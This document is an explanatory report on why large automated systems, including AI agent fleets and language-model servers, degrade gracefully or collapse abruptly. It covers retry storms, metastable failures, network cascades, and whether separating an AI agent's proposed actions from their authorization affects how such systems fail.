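# Graceful and abrupt failure of large automated systems under pressure

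## What do graceful and abrupt failure mean, and what is being claimed?

Large automated systems, such as web services, payment networks and fleets of AI agents, can fail in different ways under pressure, such as when work arrives too fast, errors pile up or time runs short. Some systems get worse step by step and recover when the pressure eases, which engineers call graceful degradation. Others perform normally up to a point and then lose most of their performance at once, which is abrupt failure. Computer engineers, network theorists and students of human error have each explained part of the difference. AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or changing records. A more recent explanation, from writing on these agents, is that systems tend to break suddenly at scale if they do not separate suggesting an action from authorizing it.

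### Two services under rising load

Imagine two online search services. Each has a capacity of 1,000 searches a second, the most it can complete. Its load is the number of searches that arrive each second. As load climbs from 200 to 1,000, the two services perform the same. At 1,100, the first service takes two seconds to answer instead of half a second, and it turns away the 100 searches a second that exceed its capacity. At 1,500, it turns away 500 a second. The second service's servers run out of memory and crash at 1,050, and almost nobody gets an answer.

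On a chart of completed searches per second against load, both systems' curves rise together until load reaches 1,000. Beyond that, the first stays flat and the second drops to the bottom of the chart. If the vertical axis instead shows the share of searches completed, the first curve falls gradually, to 91% at a load of 1,100, 67% at 1,500 and 50% at 2,000.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends graceful failure. A component pushed past its breaking point should return errors or results that take less computation for the extra load, while still handling requests successfully at nearly the same rate. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* also includes recovery in the definition, so the system resumes full function once load is manageable again. Its example is Google Search, which favours results from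 higher-ranked pages in busy periods, even though this makes the results somewhat less accurate, and recomputes them later. Much software runs in a state between perfect and broken, and Shaw (2024), in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, objects to the common notion that a program is either working or failed.

Trouble in one part of a system spreads further when the parts are tightly coupled. Suppose a search page also shows spelling suggestions from a separate server. If the page waits indefinitely for that server, the two are tightly coupled, and the whole search service can stall if the server does. They are loosely coupled if the page gives up after a twentieth of a second and appears without suggestions. Google tells its engineers to test what happens when a nonessential server never replies, because requests waiting for it use up resources that essential work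 needs.

### Four things people call "abrupt"

In the plainest sense, abrupt failure is a steep fall in performance. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh described this with terms from materials science in *Brittle System Analysis* (1999). They compared a high-performance system that drops sharply once conditions leave their specified range with a lower-performance system that declines gradually. Hardness, H, is the level of performance inside the range, ductility, D, is the level outside it, and brittleness is the ratio H/D. To measure a design's usefulness, they weighted H by the probability that conditions stay in range and D by the probability that they do not.

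A brittle design is therefore sometimes the better choice. Suppose a brittle system has H = 10 and D = 1, a ductile one has H = 8 and D = 6, and performance is valued equally in and out of range. The brittle system is better whenever conditions stay in range more than five-sevenths of the time, or about 71%. As a measure of abruptness, however, the ratio is limited because it compares amounts of performance and doesn't capture the shape of the drop. A curve that falls at once to a low plateau can score the same as one that holds up for a while and then drops sharply. To measure steepness, an engineer has to raise the load in small increments, let the system settle at each one, and read off the slope.

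In a true jump, by contrast, performance sits at one level or the other, however finely the engineer divides the increments. Bush and colleagues' example is slotted ALOHA, a protocol in which stations transmit in shared time slots and resend after a collision. It shows both sudden jumps and hysteresis, meaning that performance drops at one setting on the way up and returns at a different setting on the way down. An engineer can therefore test for a jump by raising and then lowering the setting in small steps. The test should follow single machines where possible, because a thousand servers that each jump at a slightly different load will produce a smooth average.

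A collapse can also outlast its cause, which systems researchers call a metastable failure. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30. A second component re-sent any request that had gone unanswered for four steps. The system recovered by itself after one surge in load, but after another the backlog grew without limit and useful output collapsed, even though load had returned to 30 and capacity was still 35. In a similar simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load came down.

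In Google's example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second, but its servers start to crash at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because by then only a few servers are up at any moment and the full load falls on each one as it restarts. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. A chart drawn only while load rises would not show this. Google advises pushing a component well past its limit, both gradually and in bursts, then returning load to normal to see whether the component recovers without human help.

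In the last sense, a failure is abrupt only to the observer, because the system may decline for weeks while its operators' instruments show no problem. One cause is what *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), following Huang and colleagues, calls gray failure, in which the system appears healthy to some of its components and failed to others. For example, a server might answer every automatic health check promptly while losing one in twenty customer requests.

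Fault tolerance, the practice of building machines that keep working when parts break, can also hide decline. Antonín Svoboda's SAPO computer, which he built in Czechoslovakia in 1951, caught memory errors by a vote among three copies. With one copy broken, the other two still outvote it, so the answer is right and the failure isn't visible from outside. A second broken copy can make the vote wrong. Counting the working copies would have revealed the first failure while the answers were still right. Detecting this kind of decline therefore requires comparing the operators' own dashboard with a second, independent measurement, such as requests timed from the customer's side or a regular count of working spares.

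Writers rarely say which of the four they mean, and the word "brittle" does not make this clear. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) attributes the sense of sudden collapse past a threshold to the safety researcher David Woods, who calls its opposite graceful extensibility. A search for the glossary found 64 articles on resilience that used the word, all but three of them from materials science, construction mechanics or ecology.

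### Suggesting, authorizing and executing

A clerk drafts a payment of £4,000 to a supplier, a manager signs it, and the bank pays. The draft is a suggestion, which has no effect until something else permits it. The signature is an authorization, the decision that this particular payment may go ahead. The transfer is the execution, the step that moves the money. If the firm gives the clerk a company card, suggestion and authorization merge, because the clerk chooses what to pay and the bank pays it without a separate decision to approve the payment.

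Authorization in this sense applies to a particular action. Under the strict definition in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides on AI agents, approval covers one exact effect in one exact state of affairs, and never a goal. A manager who tells the clerk to keep the suppliers happy has therefore authorized no payment. If the manager signs off on an invoice and the supplier cancels it before the bank pays, the approval is out of date. The slides recommend checking the conditions again at the moment of execution.

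The idea's engineering precursor is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on computer security by Saltzer and Schroeder. It defines "authorize" more loosely, as granting someone access to certain information, which is closer to issuing the company card than to signing one payment. But three of its eight design principles apply directly to the clerk and the manager.

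Separation of privilege is the rule that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, so Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks.

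Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses an action unless it finds a reason to permit it. Engineers now say that such a check "fails closed", while a check that allows the action when it cannot decide "fails open". Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusal partly because it leads to fewer hidden failures, although it causes some visible stoppages. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a mistake in one that only picks out forbidden cases tends to let the wrong people in, which may go unnoticed.

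Saltzer and Schroeder meant these principles to prevent unauthorized reading, alteration and denial of use, not to manage load. They did not argue that requiring two keys makes a busy system slow down gradually. Complete mediation even adds work, because the system must check every action.

Designers of AI agents have adopted the old arrangement almost unchanged. In AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production*, the model proposes an action, a policy service decides whether to allow it, and an execution layer performs it. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) report a broad consensus that a model should not authorize its own actions. They trace this view to the reference monitor of the 1970s, a trusted component that every access has to pass through.

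There is less agreement on how separate the roles must be. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for large groups of agents, allows one process to both decide and act, as long as the decision, the instruction and the observed action remain separate records. Those records help investigators work out afterwards who allowed what, but running the roles independently would separate them more strongly. If a shared process crashes, both roles stop.

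### The claim and its three parts

No single text states the whole claim, but several each state part of it. In *Faramesh*, which presents software for enforcing a boundary between deciding and acting, Fatmi (2026) writes that agents collapse "proposal and execution into a single step". Without that boundary, Fatmi argues, "autonomy scales faster than control", and a system that meets an error tends to carry on, retry or act silently when it should refuse. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lists fault containment among the benefits of separating decision from action. Varun Raj, a cloud engineering executive, warns in TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* that a single path from reasoning to action leaves no checkpoint, and that controls weaken as such systems grow.

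These writers agree about the danger but much less about whether failure would be gradual or sudden. Raj expects the hidden decline in the form of behavioural drift, a gradual divergence in which each step looks correct and the damage has already spread by the time anyone sees it. Romanchuk and Bondar are the most emphatic about suddenness. In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), they argue that past a certain volume of decisions, approval undergoes "a phase transition in the decision regime, not a gradual loss of quality". But they are describing organizations that have a separate human approver, so their argument, if it is right, counts against the idea that separation alone prevents abrupt failure.

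Taken apart, the claim makes three assertions that evidence could support or refute:

1. Systems that merge suggestion and authorization fail abruptly.
2. Systems that separate them degrade gracefully.
3. Scale makes the difference: the two kinds behave much alike when small, and the gap opens as they grow.

Each assertion can be true or false regardless of the others. If Raj's drifting systems are typical, the first is false, but the second is unaffected. The second would be false if every action had to pass through one authorizer and that authorizer stopped, because all the actions that depend on it would stop too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' finding that metastable failures arise between components that are each stable alone may also be a problem for the second assertion, since adding an authorizer adds a component with new interactions. The third would be false if merged systems already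 broke suddenly at ten actions a day, or if growth made both kinds of system equally fragile.

"Scale" can mean more load, more decisions or more connected parts, and connections may cause harm independently of authorization. *Big is Fragile* (2016), an essay on the theory of scale, cites work in which highly interconnected networks typically break abruptly, at a relatively low threshold. A large merged system may therefore collapse because of its coupling rather than because it is merged. A fair test would compare merged and separated systems with similar coupling under the same load.

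It would also have to specify in advance what the vertical axis measures. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an assistant agent that pays a non-refundable holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the customer's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly ends the transaction, so the customer loses the deposit and has no flat. The system performed perfectly if the axis measures unauthorized disclosures, but it went from working to useless in one step if the axis measures completed rentals. A merged system might have sent the documents and secured the flat, succeeding on rentals and failing on disclosures.

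## Why do overloaded systems collapse instead of slowing down?

An ordinary queue slows down as load nears capacity, sometimes severely, and speeds up again when load falls. A collapse that outlasts its cause requires a feedback loop as well as too much work. In this loop, slowness creates extra work or destroys capacity, which slows the system further.

### Delay in an ordinary queue

The simplest model in queueing theory has one server, which handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(capacity − load). If the server can complete 100 requests a second, the average is 0.02 seconds at a load of 50 requests a second, 0.1 seconds at 90, 1 second at 99 and 10 seconds at 99.9. Requests wait even when load is below capacity because random arrivals come in clumps, and a server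 with little spare capacity takes a long time to work off each clump.

The slowdown looks abrupt on a chart because the last few requests a second add far more delay than all the others. But the server still completes every request, and the slowdown does not prolong itself. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and load jumps from 50 to 150 for ten seconds before returning to 50. The surge leaves about 500 requests waiting. The server can then clear 50 of them a second, so the backlog is gone ten seconds later.

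*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* shows that in this model, a full queue empties in time proportional to its length if load is below capacity, and almost always stays full if load is above capacity. The present load therefore determines whether the server is healthy or stuck, regardless of what happened an hour ago.

### A retry storm in numbers

Most client programs, such as a phone app or another server, set a timeout and send a request again if no answer arrives by then. This works well when a single message has been lost, but it adds work for a server that is slow because it already has too much to do.

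Suppose the same server, with a capacity of 100 requests a second and a load of 50, freezes for four seconds. Clients time out after one second and retry at once, up to twice, so each request can produce three attempts. The server handles attempts in order of arrival and cannot detect which clients have stopped waiting. In the first second of the freeze, 50 requests arrive. In the next, 50 new requests arrive along with 50 retries of the first batch. From the third second on, clients also send second retries, which brings the total to 150 attempts a second.

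When the server starts again after the freeze, 450 attempts are waiting, which is four and a half seconds of work. The clients that sent the oldest attempts have already stopped waiting, and each new attempt joins a queue too long to clear within its one-second timeout, so every attempt still times out. Clients are making only 50 new requests a second, half the server's capacity of 100, but retries raise the load to 150 attempts a second, so the backlog grows by 50 every second. Without retries, the same freeze would have left 200 requests in the queue, and the server would have cleared them in four seconds.

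Engineers distinguish throughput, the rate at which a server completes work, from goodput, the rate at which it completes work that is still useful. In a retry storm, throughput is at its maximum but goodput is close to zero. Brooker describes this condition as "Up, but down. Working, but broken" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*.

The retry storm would have died out at a lower load. If clients send 30 requests a second and try each one three times, the system receives 90 attempts a second. It can handle 100, so the backlog shrinks by 10 a second. Once the wait drops below one second, attempts start to succeed, the retries stop and recovery speeds up. The backlog can shrink this way only if clients send fewer than about 33 requests a second, which is the capacity of 100 divided by three.

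### Stable, vulnerable and metastable

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, set out a common framework for failures of this kind, which engineers had until then known by many names, including retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. It has three states:

- In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload. In the example, this means a load below 33.
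- In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a temporary overload can tip it into collapse. This covers loads from 33 to 100.
- In the metastable failure state, the system stays overloaded, with very low goodput, after the trigger has gone.

Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same stuck state and fixing one trigger leaves the others. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees but thinks they overstate how new the idea is. People in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the pattern.

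*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the load below which a system is stable. This limit is normal capacity divided by both the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load and the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. In the example, two retries multiply load by at most three and capacity does not fall, so the limit is again 33. If clients may retry without limit, the system has no stable state at any load.

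Between the two boundaries, a system can be more or less vulnerable. Huang and colleagues proved that a system recovers if, by the time the trigger ends, the loop has amplified the overload by less than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. In the example that ratio is two, so the server recovers from a freeze that ends before retries have doubled the traffic.

They also measured how narrow the margin can be. They ran MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers under a steady load of about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. Then they briefly took away most of the main server's processing power:

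| Processing power removed | Duration | Load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | normal | collapsed |
| 80% | 9 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 30% lower | recovered |

In the run that collapsed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600, and the database did not recover. An operator who had tested only the first case would have wrongly concluded that the database could survive a shock of that size with some margin.

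### Real outages

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how often this happens outside the laboratory. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the system down afterwards, and the drastic repairs that such failures tend to need. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organizations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade. Where reports gave a duration, outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

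The survey shows that metastable failures occur in more than one company's software, but it cannot show what share of all failures are metastable. Companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, and the reports often had so little detail that Huang and colleagues had to use their own judgement, marking several cases as only plausible.

Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the 21 public cases. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as faulty settings or undetected bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Huang and colleagues sort triggers into those that raise load, such as a celebrity's post, and those that cut capacity, such as a failed rack of machines.

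Some feedback loops increase the load on a system, either by adding requests, as retries do, or by making each request take more work. In one outage at Spotify, the software wrote extra diagnostic records for every request that timed out, so a failed request took more work than a successful one.

Other loops reduce capacity, as happened at Twitter. A core service there used garbage collection, in which a program periodically pauses to find and free memory it no longer needs. During a load test on a busy day, requests piled up and filled the memory. Garbage collection then took longer, which slowed the requests down and caused more of them to pile up. Engineers reduced the load in stages to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of requests that succeeded was still falling. It stayed below target until they restarted the service.

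### Why operators choose the vulnerable state

Running in the stable state is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, and the cache handles nine requests in ten, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second. But if the cache were empty at that load, all 3,000 requests would reach the database, ten times what it can handle. To be safe without the cache, the operator would have to pay for ten times the database capacity.

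An empty cache can also stay empty if the database behind it is overloaded. In a common design, when an item is missing from the cache, the application fetches it from the database and then caches it. If the database takes too long, the application times out with nothing to cache, so the next request for that item also goes to the database. Huang and colleagues built such a system and deleted the most popular items from its cache. At low request rates, the system recovered even when it lost the whole cache, but at higher rates, losing part of the cache could keep it down for the full hour of the test.

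Engineers can make a system more likely to collapse by acting on the measurements they check every week. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, since most errors on an ordinary day are isolated and a second attempt succeeds. But retries also make a rare overload more likely to turn into a collapse, and the daily figures don't show this risk.

### The DynamoDB outage of September 2015

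DynamoDB, one of the four AWS cases, gradually entered the vulnerable state and then collapsed. It is a database service that spreads its customers' tables over many storage servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, each storage server regularly requests its membership, the list of table pieces assigned to it, from a central metadata service. A server that gets no reply in time stops accepting customers' requests and retries its own.

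In the months before the outage, customers had started using a new indexing feature that could double or triple how much a large table added to these lists. Some lists grew so long that preparing them took nearly all the time allowed. AWS was not monitoring the lists' size closely enough, and customers saw no change because each list still arrived just in time.

At 2:19 a.m. on 20 September, a brief network fault cut off some of the storage servers. When it ended, they all requested their lists from the metadata service at once. The service slowed down and did not reply within the time limit, so the servers took themselves out of use and sent their requests again. The extra load also delayed replies to servers that the fault had not affected, and many of those dropped out too. By 2:37, customers' requests were failing at a far higher rate than at any time in the previous three years, and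 the failure rate settled at about 55%.

AWS engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too busy to process their instructions. At 5:06 they decided to pause the storage servers' requests to it, which reduced the load enough for them to add the capacity. Service was close to normal at 7:10, almost five hours after a fault that the system would ordinarily have handled without affecting customers.

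### What the formal models add and dispute

Bronson and colleagues conceded that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Several groups have since built mathematical models to find vulnerable systems before they fail.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* describes a server with two numbers, the requests in its queue and the failed requests waiting for a retry. For every combination of the two, the model gives the most likely next change. When both numbers are small, the queue tends to empty. For a server that completes 10 requests a second, receives 9.5 and has a nine-second timeout, the queue tends to grow instead once somewhere between 65 and 100 requests are waiting. Simple arithmetic gives a similar threshold, since 90 waiting requests take nine seconds to serve, which is as long as the timeout.

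In this analysis, a system is metastable if it has at least two groups of states that it enters quickly and leaves only very rarely. By this definition, a collapsed server will eventually recover by chance, when a lull in arrivals lasts long enough. But the expected time to recovery rises so steeply with the length of the queue that an operator can't rely on this.

Engineers can use such a model to compare designs before building them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server with a capacity of 10 requests a second, a normal load of 5 and a five-second timeout, then raised the load to 15 for ten minutes. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to serve, so the server can still answer every request it accepts before the timeout. A full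 queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

The predictions are approximate. When Isaacs and colleagues repeated the failure on real cloud machines running a dummy service, the share of traffic made up of retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and they had not yet found out why. They think results from models have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

In Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, the stuck state can be truly permanent. Their model server handles 3 requests per round and has room for 10, and requests start to time out when more than 4 are waiting. After a single spike of 10, the server completes 3 requests in each round and 3 retries take their place. The queue never empties, even if clients send nothing new ever again. (The model puts no limit on how often a request can be retried. In the earlier example, with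 two retries at most, the server would recover if new requests stopped.)

The same paper proves that metastability requires a feedback cycle. Without one, a system's output can depend only on its inputs over some fixed number of recent rounds, so a trigger older than that has no further effect. But a cycle alone is not enough. An ordinary queue has one, because its length depends on its length a moment ago, and it still recovers.

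In their 2026 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom of metastability, which is usually described as overload that sustains itself. The underlying fault, in their account, is a ring of components in which each component's attempt to stabilize disturbs the next. In a retry storm, clients' retries overload the server, which spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered, so other clients are left waiting until they retry too. Such a ring does harm only if the order of work in the system gives priority to the disturbances. A server that answered original requests before retries could recover with the same load and capacity.

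Their definition also covers failures that do not look like overload. On a large gaming platform, the software that manages a group of servers endlessly increased and decreased the number of active machines. The two accounts predict the same collapse in a retry storm and differ mainly over the remedy. Operators can use Huang and colleagues' formula to calculate how far to reduce the load, while Farahbakhsh and colleagues' analysis suggests changing the order of work.

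### Cache collapse in servers for AI agents

In November 2026 three groups published experiments on the servers that run language models, and all three produced metastable failures. AI agents load these servers in an unusual way. An agent calls the model many times in a session, and each call sends the whole conversation so far, with the latest result added at the end. To avoid reprocessing the same text, the server keeps its earlier calculations in memory, which engineers call prefix caching. It then has to process only the new tokens, or word fragments, perhaps a thousand per call, but if the earlier calculations are missing, it has to process the entire conversation, often 10,000 to 40,000 tokens.

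In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, at about 70% of the load the server could sustain with a working cache, but one run also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In 9 pairs, only the run with the burst collapsed and stayed down, and there was no pair in which only the other run collapsed. In a typical collapse, the share of text that the server found in its cache fell from about 95% to about 10%, throughput dropped by half or more, and the number of unfinished sessions grew from around 10 to well over 100.

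When calls slow down, sessions last longer, so more of them are open at once. Their conversations no longer all fit in memory, so the server discards each one's calculations before its next call and then has to recompute them, which slows the calls further. With caching switched off, a burst of similar size left a backlog that slowly shrank afterwards. An uncached server is less efficient, but it already recomputes everything on each call, so overload doesn't add that extra work.

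In two of the remaining pairs, both runs collapsed, so chance clusters of arrivals were enough to overload the server without a burst. Burst size alone did not determine the outcome either, as one burst of 17 extra sessions did no lasting harm while bursts of 11 and 13 caused collapse. Huang and Liu estimated that a server that recomputes everything can finish about 0.013 sessions a second, a little over a third of the 0.035 it had been handling comfortably. This reduced capacity is the equivalent of the 33 requests a second in the retry example.

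*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same loop in different server software. The server recovered within twenty minutes from a ten-minute surge that raised arrivals by a third. After a surge that doubled arrivals, goodput over the next hour was 17 sessions instead of 138. There was little warning, because the server had been processing text at a twelfth of its maximum rate and the usual measures of load all suggested ample room.

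A further test showed that a buildup of open sessions was keeping the server down. Lu and colleagues sent a burst of short sessions and, in one run, terminated all those still open when the burst ended. Service returned within two minutes. In a second run, they let the sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes more. By then, so many ordinary sessions had accumulated that the slowdown continued without the original ones.

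They describe the process with a simple equation. If N is the number of open sessions, λ the rate at which new ones arrive and D(N) the rate at which sessions finish, then

dN/dt = λ − D(N).

The rate at which sessions finish, D, rises at first with the number of open sessions, N, then falls once the cache is too small for them all. A moderate arrival rate therefore equals D at two values of N. Near the lower value, a few extra sessions raise D, which brings N back down. Above the upper value, sessions arrive faster than they finish, so N keeps growing. A surge does lasting damage if it pushes N past the upper value, and a smaller surge is enough when the ordinary load is higher, because the two values are closer together. Lu and colleagues tested the model on 36 simulated set-ups. It correctly flagged all 17 in which the cache was the first part to fail, but it also flagged 8 of the other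 19.

Plain retries can bring down a model server too. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports tests in which calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. When clients did not retry, normal service returned eight to nine minutes after the surge. When they retried up to three times, no call that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge received a complete answer. This was predictable, since four attempts per call at 0.6 times capacity produce a load of 2.4 times capacity. The result was the same with three language models.

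All of this evidence comes from test servers with synthetic or replayed traffic, not commercial outages, but the tests allowed control over the cause. Zhang and Wang changed only whether clients retry, and Huang and Liu changed only whether there was a burst. The collapse occurred under some conditions and not others, even though no test altered which component proposes an action and which approves it.

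Authorization does not appear in the formulas either, which contain load, capacity, timeouts, retries and cache size. A search service that authorizes nothing can collapse in a retry storm, while a system that merges suggestion with authorization can slow down as harmlessly as an ordinary queue if it has no such feedback loop. Separating the two could make failure more gradual only by changing one of these quantities. An authorizer might reduce load by refusing some of the work, but it also adds a server with its own queue and its own clients that can time out. DynamoDB's storage servers needed a response from a separate service to keep accepting requests, and that service was the part that became overloaded.

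## How does one local failure become a system-wide one?

A retry storm overloads a whole service at once. Other collapses start in one part, whose failure either puts extra load on the remaining parts or deprives them of something they need. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Physicists and network theorists have modeled how such failures spread. Their models include no people authorizing actions, so they show how abruptly a system can fail because of its structure alone.

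### A rope with a breaking point

In 1926 Frederick Thomas Peirce introduced the fibre bundle model to estimate the strength of materials. A weight hangs from many parallel strands, which share it equally. Each strand has its own breaking strength, and when one snaps, the remaining strands take over its load. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (Sarkar, Biswas and Chakrabarti, 2026) works through the case in which strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that 30% of the strands are weaker than 0.3.

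Let σ be the weight divided by the original number of strands, and let U be the share of strands still intact. Each survivor then carries σ/U. That load breaks every strand weaker than σ/U, and these make up a share σ/U of the original bundle. After the next round of breaking, the intact share is therefore

U(next) = 1 − σ/U.

Breaking stops when a round leaves U unchanged, which means U = 1 − σ/U, or U² − U + σ = 0. The solution that an intact bundle reaches is

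U = (1 + √(1 − 4σ))/2.

If σ is greater than 1/4, the number under the square root is negative and the equation has no solution. Every round then breaks more strands until none are left.

| Load per original strand (σ) | Strands surviving | Extra load that broke the latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 0.09 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 0.07 |
| 0.21 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 0.24 | 60% | 0.03 |
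| 0.25 | 50% | 0.01 |
| above 0.25 | none | – |

The bundle declines gradually at first, then faster, and then drops from 50% to nothing. The acceleration can give some warning. Each small addition of weight breaks more strands than the one before, and the bundle takes longer to settle. Near its resting point at σ = 0.16, each round of breaking closes three-quarters of the remaining gap, but at 0.24 it closes only a third. Some researchers look for a further warning in the sizes of the bursts of breaking, measuring how unequal they are with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes.

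These signs help only if the load rises slowly and someone is tracking how many strands break. None of them appear if the load jumps from 0.16 to 0.26. The collapse can also look like a recovery. At σ = 0.26, the first round breaks 26% of the strands, the second 9% and the third 5%. By the seventh round, with about half the strands left, the loss is down to 2%. Then the losses grow again, and the last quarter of the bundle breaks in the fourteenth round.

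The breaking point depends on the mix of strong and weak strands. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that a bundle with more strong strands than weak ones holds until σ reaches about 0.38, when two-thirds of its strands are still intact. A bundle with more weak strands fails at about 0.15, with four-ninths intact. In both, the number of intact strands falls at an accelerating rate before the bundle suddenly collapses. The calculation is harder if a broken strand's load falls only on its neighbours, because stress then concentrates around the damage, so researchers mostly study that case by simulation.

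### When a few parts carry most of the load

Traffic in a network follows routes, so a failed part does not pass its load equally to all the others. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), modelled a network in which every pair of nodes, such as routers or power stations, exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load, L, is the number of these paths that run through it. Since capacity costs money, they gave each node a capacity, C, only somewhat above its normal load:

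C = (1 + α)L.

If the tolerance parameter α is 0.2, each node can carry 20% more than its usual load. Motter and Lai then removed one node and rerouted its traffic along the next shortest paths. Any node whose load exceeded its capacity failed permanently, which diverted more traffic. They repeated the calculation until no node was overloaded.

The first test used networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When every node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the network lost more than 20% of its nodes. Removing a random node did little damage on average. In a network where every node had exactly three links, removing a node of any kind caused no cascade, even with a margin of only 5%.

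In this model, a global cascade therefore occurs only if load is very unevenly distributed and the node that fails is one of the most heavily loaded. An engineer who tests such a network by switching off random nodes will probably conclude that it is robust. The nodes with the most links are also not always the most dangerous to lose. On a map of the western US power grid, removing one high-load node left less than half the network connected, even with double capacity, but removing the nodes with the most links caused no global cascade.

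A failure can cause damage far from where it starts. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies a version of the model to Britain's high-voltage grid, where the loss of one line sets off distant failures. An operator who watches only the area around the first fault would miss them.

### Networks that depend on each other

A failure can also spread without overload when parts depend on each other. For example, a power station may need a computer to control it, while the computer needs electricity from the station. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, showed that this mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into an abrupt collapse.

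In one model of network failure, a node works only if it belongs to its network's giant component, the one connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. In a single network whose nodes have an average of four randomly placed links each, removing nodes at random shrinks the giant component smoothly until it vanishes when 75% of the nodes are gone.

Failures can spread between two networks, A and B, when each node in A is paired with one node in B and neither works without the other. Removing some nodes from A disables their partners in B. This breaks up B, and nodes cut off from B's giant component fail as well. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks up A further, and so on. If both networks average k links per node, the pair collapses when the share of A's nodes left after the initial removal falls to 2.4554/k. Just before that point, 1.2564/k of all the nodes still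 work. With an average of four links per node, the pair collapses after only 39% of A's nodes are removed, and the working share drops from 31% to zero.

The jump is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite one, there is a range of damage that the pair sometimes survives and sometimes does not. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, so a network 100 times larger has a range ten times narrower. Growth alone therefore makes the failure more sudden.

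The result depends on strong assumptions: every node has exactly one partner, the pairing and the first failures are random, and no node has a backup. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews what happens when only some nodes need a partner, for example because the others have emergency power. The collapse is still abrupt if 80% of the nodes in each network are dependent, but if only 10% are, the decline is smooth, as in a single network.

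Havlin and colleagues use Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003 to illustrate the mechanism. They run their model on real maps of the Italian power grid and the communication network that controls it, assigning each server to the nearest power station, but they do not reconstruct what happened that night. In the simulation, one failed station disables four servers. Three more servers lose their connection to the rest, and the damage passes back and forth between the two networks until more than half the system is down.

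### Normal accidents and the reply to them

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are almost certain over the years in systems that combine two properties. One is interactive complexity, in which several small faults combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, which leaves operators no time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but has slack. A nuclear power station has both properties, and Perrow regarded the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as normal in this sense.

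Safety devices do not necessarily keep a local failure from spreading, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Maintenance crews may also neglect a component when they know it has a backup.

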